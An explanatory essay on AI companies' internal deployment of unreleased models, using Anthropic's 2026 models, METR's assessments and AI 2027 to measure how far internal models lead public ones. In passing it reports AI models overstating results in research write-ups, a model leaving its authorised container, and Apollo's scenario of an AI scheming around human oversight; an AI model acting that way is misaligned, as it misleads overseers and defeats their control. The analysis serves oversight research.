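# Tracking internal deployment of AI models, not just public releases

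## What internal deployment is and how it differs from public release

A company that trains a large AI model is usually also its first user. Its engineers write code, run experiments and prepare training data with the new model for weeks or months before any customer can try it, and some models never reach customers at all. This practice is usually called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same definition but excludes systems that engineers are still building, so internal deployment begins once the system does useful work. Public release means making a model available to people outside the developer, whether to everyone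 or to paying customers.

Internal deployment drew little attention until 2025, when Apollo's report and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, popularized the claim that the most consequential use of AI happens first inside the companies that build it, above all in AI R&D. AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces more capable models. If the claim holds, anyone who forecasts AI progress or regulates it by following product launches is working from late information.

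### From training run to release

In pretraining, a model learns from a vast body of text, and in post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant that behaves as intended. Engineers save copies during training, called checkpoints (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls them snapshots), so a developer holds several versions of what outsiders will later know under one name. One of them may be a "helpful only" version, which complies with requests that the finished product would refuse.

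Staff begin to use a checkpoint when it seems useful enough for their work. A few people may try it before the rest of the company, though developers seldom publish the dates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, is unusually specific. Early signs in training pointed to very strong capabilities, and Anthropic was concerned that the model could damage the company's own infrastructure. It therefore held a 24-hour alignment review, a check on whether the model might act against its developers' intentions, before opening an early version to widespread internal use. Anthropic had never held such a review before internal use. Staff got the unfinished model on 24 February 2026, but most of the results in the card come from a later, final snapshot.

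Once most staff have access to a model, the company may next give it to a few chosen outsiders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. Google similarly withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public on 30 September 2026 and allowed only limited access, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By Apollo's definition, a model released this way is no longer purely internal, even though nearly everyone outside the company still can't use it.

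After deploying a model internally, a developer may release it to the public or keep it in house. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Meta used TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, only on its own Instagram and Facebook code. Stix and colleagues, who collected these cases, acknowledge that they found little other evidence in the public record. They expect more models to stay in house, because a developer that can automate its own researchers' work may earn more from keeping a model than from selling it.

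### How use inside the company differs

Apollo's report names three features that set internal deployment apart: the system itself, with its safeguards and permissions; privileged access; and privileged application. Apollo calls its account of the system speculative because it could not see inside the companies. Anthropic has published a good deal since then, so some of the speculation can now be checked against evidence.

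Internally deployed models may have fewer safeguards and much wider permissions than public ones. A public model comes with training to refuse harmful requests, filters on its output and terms of use. A developer can use a model internally before adding any of these, and has a reason to, because safeguards often reduce capability. An internal research agent might also read the company's private code, change it and launch training runs, while a customer's chatbot has no access to the developer's servers.

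Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes how staff used the model extensively as an autonomous agent, with and without frequent human involvement, for work that included training other models. The model could use the company's computing resources but could not manage access controls. Anthropic conceded that limits on the model's permissions were not enough to rule out any of the routes to harm it had examined. The report also describes monitoring, sandboxes and blocking classifiers (programs that detect and stop forbidden requests) for internal deployments. Having fewer safeguards than a public release therefore does not mean having none, and Anthropic's internal safeguards are more accurately described as different than as fewer.

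An internal setting can remove safeguards for many people who are not company employees. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models from May 2025 until April 2026. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and they had been vetted by outside vendors, not Anthropic.

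Internal access is privileged both in who has it and in how much it lets them do. Stix and colleagues envisage access for the whole company, selected teams, or a few people such as the leadership, and add that other AI systems may also be users. Mythos Preview belongs in the first category, since Anthropic describes it as widely deployed among its staff, though they are still a tiny group compared with the public. Kwon and Casper put more weight on what users can do. Customers reach a model through an interface that meters and logs their use, whereas an employee may be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request. That employee could then change how the model behaves for every colleague who relies on it, whether maliciously or by accident.

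The third difference is what staff do with a model. Apollo describes a range of uses, from light professional help, through handing over parts of a project, to a virtual worker that makes its own decisions on large pieces of the company's work. AI R&D is the central use because AI researchers are the company's scarcest and most expensive labour. Apollo's main threat scenarios, a loss of control over AI systems and an unnoticed build-up of power, both start from this use. Everyday use looks more modest. The examples of internal use in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its June models include investigating a new way to steer a model, translating safety-test prompts, and hardening an evaluation pipeline after a single instruction.

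Computing power widens all of these differences, because two groups with the same model can get different results if one has more computing power. A model with fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training) can do better work when it has longer to reason, makes many attempts at a problem, or runs as a large team of copies. Customers pay for each of these and run into usage limits. Staff work at the company that runs the training clusters, and Stix and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that systems helping to train their successors will get large amounts of that computing power, though they give no figures.

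### Anthropic's models in 2026

Anthropic's year is the best-documented example of a company using models that the public could not.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic staff |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview, announced | Staff and a small set of partners |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Staff and vetted partners |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public, with added safeguards |
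| By 15 July | Model 2 | Staff |
| 14 August | Model 2, disclosed in a risk report | Staff |

Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5 to the public in June instead. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model that scores modestly higher than Mythos Preview on tests of autonomous work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) was therefore imprecise in treating the June launch as a public version of the model held back in April. Anthropic had already used the new model extensively inside the company before the launch.

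Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights but differ in the classifiers around Fable. These classifiers respond to requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, to attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and to work that would speed up frontier AI development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to an older and weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. This matters for tracking AI R&D because, from 9 June, the public could use Fable 5 for most things but by design still got Opus for the core tasks of building a rival model.

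Anthropic deployed Model 2 only to its own staff. It disclosed the model in its August risk report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, and wrote that it had no current plans to release it. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without meaning to release them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) takes the model to be for internal use only, which goes slightly beyond "no current plans". He also points out that the report covers events only up to 15 July, so the public learned of Model 2 at least a month after staff had it. Companies do not always deploy the models they train, even internally. The same report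 mentions Model 1, which was roughly on a level with the Mythos models and which Anthropic did not expect to be widely used even inside the company.

### Two ways to state the lead

The internal-public gap is how far a company's best internally used model is ahead of its best publicly available one. It can be measured in time or in test scores. The calendar lag is the time from the day most staff can use a model to the day the public can use one as capable. The capability gap is the difference between the two models' test scores on a given day.

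Both require seemingly minor decisions that affect the result. The calendar lag for Mythos Preview starts on 24 February and ends on 9 June if Fable 5 counts as its equal. That assumption is fair for ordinary programming but wrong for cybersecurity, where Fable falls back to Opus. For Model 2, the lag continues until the public has an equally good model, under any name and, on a broader reading, from any developer.

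Measuring a capability gap requires scoring both models on the same scale. For Anthropic's models, that scale is usually the AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. *If it's not safe for the public*, a LessWrong post by Brinton, compares internal and public scores day by day, using a chart that dates each internal model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. The gap grows when staff get a better model and narrows when the public does. It can also reopen, as it did when Anthropic rolled Fable back for a period, and Brinton's average depends on whether that period is counted.

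The calendar lag between internal and public models can change while the capability gap stays the same. Suppose the best internal model is six points ahead of the best public one. If public models gain one point a month, they need six months to catch up. If they gain two points a month, they need three months. A shrinking lag may therefore mean that a company is releasing its models sooner, or only that internal and public models are both improving faster.

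### What a count of releases leaves out

When a model is released publicly, customers complain, researchers run their own tests, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart, whether or not the developer likes it. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use prompts none of this scrutiny, and that information comes out only when the company chooses to disclose it. In March 2026, a list of public releases would have shown Claude Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's most capable model, although staff were already using Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own February risk report would not have corrected the list, because it made claims only about Opus 4.6 and weaker models, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

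Outsiders who ask a company about its internal deployment do not always get an answer. In a letter of 2 September to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained about the company's answers on a series of security incidents. Anthropic had not addressed a question about how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, the sealed-off environment in which it is supposed to run. METR received much more information, including a private version of the August risk report and extensive other data, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It could share its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration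 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Kwon and Casper slightly overstate the silence, since employees talk. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. Such leaks can reveal that a powerful model exists and that people who work near it are uneasy, but they are a poor substitute for the dates and test scores that either measure of the gap requires.

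Internal models are also harder to count than public ones. Public models come in numbered versions because customers want a product that stays the same from week to week. Inside a company nobody needs that stability, so engineers can keep adjusting a model, connecting it to other systems and creating variants without ever declaring a new one.

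## Deciding whether internal models matter more than public ones

The case for watching internal models more closely than public ones has five steps:

1. A company's best models exist inside it before outsiders can use them.
2. The company puts those models to work on AI R&D.
3. That work makes the next models arrive sooner.
4. As research speeds up, the company has less reason to release its best models.
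5. Large effects and risks therefore arise before the public has seen the models that cause them.

Not every reason for tracking internal models depends on all five claims. For someone worried that a foreign government will steal a model, the model only has to exist. Someone who forecasts AI progress also needs the claim about the speed-up. The claim that companies will hold more back matters to those who expect public releases to become a steadily worse guide to what companies have. A reader who doubts recursive self-improvement can still have good reason to ask what a company runs internally.

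### How the argument runs in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through four generations of models. OpenBrain uses each one to help build the next. The scenario gives every model a research speed-up multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

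| Model | In use at OpenBrain | What the public gets by October 2027 | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Agent-1 in early 2026, the cheaper Agent-1-mini in late 2026 | 1.5 times, later 2 times |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | No release | 3 times |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | The cheaper and weaker Agent-3-mini in July 2027 | 4 times in March, 10 times in June |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | No release, but a leak to the press in October | 50 times |

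The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 assumes account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal speed. In June 2027, a tenfold speed-up in algorithms therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast. The scenario also allows for bottlenecks. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but they only quadruple the pace of algorithmic research.

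OpenBrain releases models when rivals catch up. It releases Agent-1 once several competitors match its previous public model, and Agent-3-mini when competitors approach what OpenBrain had in January. The company keeps Agent-2 internal. Its official reason is that the model might be able to escape and copy itself, but it also wants to concentrate on AI R&D. For the first half of 2027, customers have products built on Agent-1 while OpenBrain's research runs at three to ten times its old speed. The British government's AI testing institute knows no more than the customers do, because OpenBrain had promised to share models with it before deployment but defined deployment as external release.

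*AI 2027* is a scenario, and its authors have since moved their dates later. They explained after publication that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed their median for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply, back by a year and a half. They still called 2027 a serious possibility. A December 2025 note gives Eli Lifland's median at publication as 2030, after he allowed for factors outside the forecasting model. The later dates don't change the order of events. The scenario is useful mainly for showing how the five steps could fit together, but it gives no independent evidence that they will.

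### The head start and its use in AI R&D

The first two steps are the best supported. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview and Model 2 when the public could not, and they used Mythos Preview to help train other models. Mills reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. One of Anthropic's mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude.

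Kokotajlo (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when the public hears of it. His guess is about announcement, which can come well before release.

Companies also have an obvious motive to use their best models for research. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company goes from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They cite OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whose median estimate for the full automation of his own job was 2029. But "applying a model to AI R&D" can mean anything from translating test prompts to choosing what to research next, and a company can use AI in every part of its work without producing its next model any sooner.

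### Whether internal models speed up their successors

Small differences in the assumed speed-up matter because progress compounds. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so the same result takes a third of the computing power. They then suppose that an internal model raises the yearly improvement to ninefold. The company would then make a year's progress at the original rate in six months, since 9^0.5 = 3.

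Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but by the definition in *AI 2027* it is a multiplier of two. A multiplier of three would mean a 27-fold improvement each year (3^3) and a year's progress in four months. Anyone comparing published speed-ups needs to know which of these quantities each author multiplied.

Google DeepMind's own evidence counts against any large speed-up. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was taking over some components of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reports that the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that Google DeepMind attributed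 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

This is a serious objection because Google DeepMind, unlike most sceptics, can see its own internal models. The objection is also plausible, because AI could write most of the code without making the whole process much shorter. Suppose coding takes a third of a research project. If AI did all of it instantly, the project would still take two thirds as long, a speed-up of only 1.5 times. The rest of the time goes on running experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to try next.

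In November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nonetheless told Morris (2026) that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains. The remark appears in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (roughly, "DeepMind: our AI models are developing themselves"). It is compatible with the report if AI contributes to many separate improvements without shortening the full cycle, or if something changed after the assessment. Where the two conflict, the report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements. The pace may also differ between companies, and METR found faster progress at Anthropic.

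Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested whether models could come up with a research idea of their own. The task, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), was based on a recent paper that the models had never seen. Its human authors had invented a training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and Epoch asked the models to find a method that worked as well. After using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

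The result is strong evidence that these models cannot yet do AI research without people. It is weaker evidence against a modest speed-up, because a model can save researchers time by coding and running experiments that a human has thought of. In *AI 2027*, Agent-1 makes research 50% faster while still failing at simple long tasks. Epoch also tested only one invention, and Anthropic's staff had been using a stronger model than Fable 5 since at least July. But if people answer every poor result from a public model by saying that the internal one is better, outsiders can never show that there is no speed-up.

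### Whether companies will hold more back

Stix and colleagues expect AI companies to compete in a "winner takes all" market, where the first to reach human-level AI gains a lead that others can't close. Releasing a strong model would give competitors access to it too. Their clearest example is Safe Superintelligence, a company that says it will make only one product, a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). It would presumably keep any model it builds before then internal.

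The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow across the leading companies. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he first points out that when progress speeds up, a release delay of the same length leaves a larger capability gap.

Patel thinks the lag will lengthen too. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance AI R&D, such as building classifiers and interfaces, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners, and training the model to design slides. Patel also thinks AI is a year or two from automating some white-collar jobs from start to finish, and companies may fear a public or government backlash if each new model threatens another group of workers. The income from today's models may also look small compared with the reward for reaching superintelligence first.

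Kokotajlo predicts similar behaviour for partly different reasons. Leaders who have AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, may hide it so that competitors don't race harder and the government doesn't shut them down.

Mills reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, because many no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Others think the companies should stop training new models entirely. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Patel makes the same point in arguing that companies should release a model before using it to build its successor.

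Revenue and competition, by contrast, give companies reasons to release their best models. AI companies need vast sums for computing power, and paying customers help them raise the money. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. With rivals this close, a company that holds back its best model may lose customers within weeks.

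Google had kept Argon from the public despite that competition. A company may also find ways to earn money from a model without releasing it. Some of the people Mills describes would keep the most capable models internal and offer outsiders products for fields such as science, mathematics and business. If customers will pay for those products, revenue becomes a weaker reason to release the models publicly.

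So far, companies have mostly delayed or restricted their best models. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but the public had Fable 5 two months later. Model 2 is a better example of a company keeping a model for itself, though Anthropic called it exploratory. Competition probably limits how long a company can wait, so the size of its lead matters. A company six months ahead of its competitors could keep its best model to itself for most of that time and still sell the best product on the market.

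### What can happen before a release

Some dangers require no speed-up at all. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from January 2025, criticises safety policies that concentrate on testing a model before its public release. Such tests make sense for cars and toys, whose main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it:

- Thieves may steal the weights and use the model for harm.
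- Employees may misuse it for their own ends.
- The model may pursue goals that its developers did not intend, even during training.

A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these. Theft is especially hard to rule out because it remains possible as long as the weights exist, even if nobody is using the model. METR wanted companies to keep testing before release, but also to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, secure the weights earlier, monitor internal use and disclose more about unreleased models. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, 13 months later, was a step in that direction, although a day leaves little time to find a subtle problem.

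Apollo's two threat scenarios depend more heavily on the speed-up. The first is loss of control through scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. Stix and colleagues imagine a system with the broad task of improving AI R&D. It does well, so the company gives it more computing power and freedom. Over time it comes to treat human oversight as an obstacle and works around it. Rapid research makes this harder to notice because the company has a reason to replace each model before anyone has finished checking it. Researchers have seen crude scheming in controlled tests, but the full scenario is hypothetical and requires the behaviour to survive every check the company makes.

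In the second scenario, the AI follows instructions, and the danger comes from the people who control it. A company, or a few people within it, could use rapid internal advances to gain economic and political power. Stix and colleagues argue that outsiders might not notice, because progress through better software doesn't require new data centres that they could see. In the extreme case, a small group could attempt a coup, using AI to do work that once required many willing conspirators.

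Kokotajlo worries about how few people would make the decisions. He expects a few dozen to be responsible for checking whether a secret AGI is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which warnings to take seriously. He compares this secrecy to that of the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race between developers. He now believes they will race about as hard either way, and that letting outside scientists study the latest models would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to making them safe.

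Complete secrecy looks difficult at present, since more than two dozen people spoke to Mills. Kokotajlo answers that automated research will need fewer people than earlier secret projects did, so fewer could talk.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They still call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. If they are right about the pace, a stronger model inside an AI company will change little in a hospital or a government office until people there reorganise their work around it, which they can hardly begin to do before they have access. Public models and their adoption would then be a better guide to AI's economic effects than the models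 companies use internally.

The three also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, this matters for the speed-up too, because tests can check code much faster than anyone can check a choice of research direction. Epoch's models did poorly at that kind of open-ended work.

One reply to the argument from slow organisational change is that AI companies face fewer barriers to adoption than almost anyone else. They build the tools, their staff know how to use them, and they don't need outside customers to change anything. Another is that some effects don't depend on adoption. Someone who steals a model's weights can use them without waiting for other organisations to change how they work. Mills attributes several of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hack of Hugging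 Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The argument is therefore much stronger for jobs and economic growth than for security.

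## Estimating how far internal models are ahead

To estimate how far internal models are ahead of public ones, an outsider collects evidence about unreleased models, dates each model by when most staff could use it, scores internal and public models on the same scale, and reports the lead in both time and points. Only Anthropic currently publishes enough to do all of this, and even then the result depends on what the company has agreed to disclose.

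### Collecting evidence and weighing it

Evidence about internal models comes from risk reports, system cards, outside assessments, company statistics and the press. AI companies control most of this evidence, so how much weight an item deserves depends on who gathered the data, who decided what to publish, and whether anyone else could check it.

Risk reports have the most detail. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company reviews models before internal deployment and monitors their use afterwards. thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing much that it didn't have to, assuming it hasn't left out the worst without saying so.

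The evidence in such reports can still be weak. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about automated R&D and found that it did not adequately support the report's conclusion that risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence that included its own tests.

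*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public report for August differed from a private version that METR could see. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public wording was accurate, but it would also have been accurate if the speed-up had been 1.3. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

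The rate of improvement matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic crosses the threshold when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to AI R&D, and AI is a plausible cause. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

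Outside assessments also differ in how independent they are. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied, a questionnaire and an interview. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, and Anthropic could edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. In the November assessment of AI R&D, Anthropic could again redact material, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on what was removed. Without that disclosure, readers can't tell whether an account is complete.

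Company statistics mostly measure activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it. Even a correct figure would measure only how much AI helps staff, not how far the company's internal model is ahead of publicly available models. Press reports such as Mills's give no scores to chart.

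### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment is the most thorough outside study of how fast a company's internal models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

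METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to list its shares, and that during the assessment its chief executive called for slower AI progress. A finding of rapid progress could help the company with investors and support his warning, so Anthropic had little obvious reason to make its progress look slow.

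METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement it could publish uses the AECI:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 to 3 plausible |
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
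| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making nearly two years of progress in one. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case adding those developers' models would distort the comparison.

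METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have little evidence for testing the 80% estimate. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) notes that two of the 11 researchers METR quoted named hiring as the largest cause or one of the two largest. Another preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic had redacted it.

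Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence. Anthropic told METR they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to read it. Outsiders can check the AECI trend, but they can't see most of the evidence behind METR's judgement.

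Doubling the overall rate of progress requires a much larger boost to researchers. Like AI 2027, Cotra separates progress due to better algorithms from progress due to more training compute. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If algorithms contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the required speedup in algorithmic progress.

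Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power for experiments stays fixed, then labour must grow by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, so doubling or tripling progress takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra arrives at roughly ten times today. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, since Cotra's assumptions are simple and METR's earlier research found that people answer such surveys poorly.

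In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) bring the AI 2027 team's forecasts forward again in response to METR's figures. They calculate that AI had made AI progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months before, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% in even their most aggressive model. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

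### Dating each model

METR's chart dates a model from when most of a company's staff got it. This is a sensible starting point because a model can't do much for the company's research while only a few testers have it, and it may not yet be useful during training.

Many sources show only that internal use had begun by a certain date. For example, the August risk report shows that staff had Model 2 by 15 July, but they could have had it earlier. A lag measured from 15 July is therefore a minimum.

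The score must also come from the version that staff had on that date. Pairing the scores of Mythos Preview's final snapshot with the February date, for example, would exaggerate the lead. METR's chart avoids this by plotting early versions of Mythos Preview and Model 3 separately.

### Putting models on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the known results. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale, and the index can keep rising after the easier benchmarks stop distinguishing between models. Anthropic's version uses the company's own results, which include unreleased models. A point on either scale has no everyday meaning, so its size is clear only when compared with the number of points models usually gain in a year.

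*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that including Anthropic's internal models rules out the explanation that progress jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, and had the same rate before and after. The public models alone could fit that explanation. The paper reports that the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, in an earlier system card, to 1.9 times.

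dprkay replotted the chart and agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit. But a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. A new model may also take time to affect research, because training takes a while and researchers have to learn to use it. Starting the faster growth ten weeks after staff got Mythos Preview gives 1.69 times. dprkay suspects that METR is right about the current pace, but that progress for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5 times the old rate.

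The difference matters for forecasting because one unusually strong model may create a large lead that soon disappears, while permanently faster progress widens the lead for as long as the release delay stays the same. The chart has too few models, with too much uncertainty about each, to tell which explanation is right.

### Converting points into months

Brinton used METR's chart to calculate the gap between internal and public models on each day from late February, when staff got the early Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got Model 4. The average gap was about 5 AECI points. It rises to 5.4 if the period when Anthropic had rolled Fable back is included, and falls to 4.5 under another way of counting.

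The gap can be converted into time by dividing it by the points gained per year. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. If METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup refers to the same trend line, the earlier pace was 29 ÷ 1.9, or about 15.3 points a year.

| Average gap | Months of progress at the earlier pace | Months of progress at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 3.5 | 1.9 |
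| 5 points | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 5.4 points | 4.2 | 2.2 |

So an analyst who says Anthropic's staff were four months ahead and one who says two may agree about the models and differ only in which pace of progress they use. The recent pace is better for estimating how soon public models will catch up. The earlier pace shows how large the lead would have seemed in 2024 or 2025.

The pace of progress is uncertain too. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times corresponds to about 23 to 43 points a year. Combined with Brinton's range for the gap, that gives a lead of 1.3 to 2.8 months. A fair summary for this period is an average gap of about 5 points, or roughly two months of progress, with one to three months plausible.

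The same calculation can convert a time lag into a capability gap. A three-month lag leaves a gap of 3.8 points at the earlier pace and 7.3 at the recent one. A company can therefore keep the same release schedule while the gap between its internal and public models nearly doubles, so Patel's argument about faster progress cannot be tested with release dates alone.

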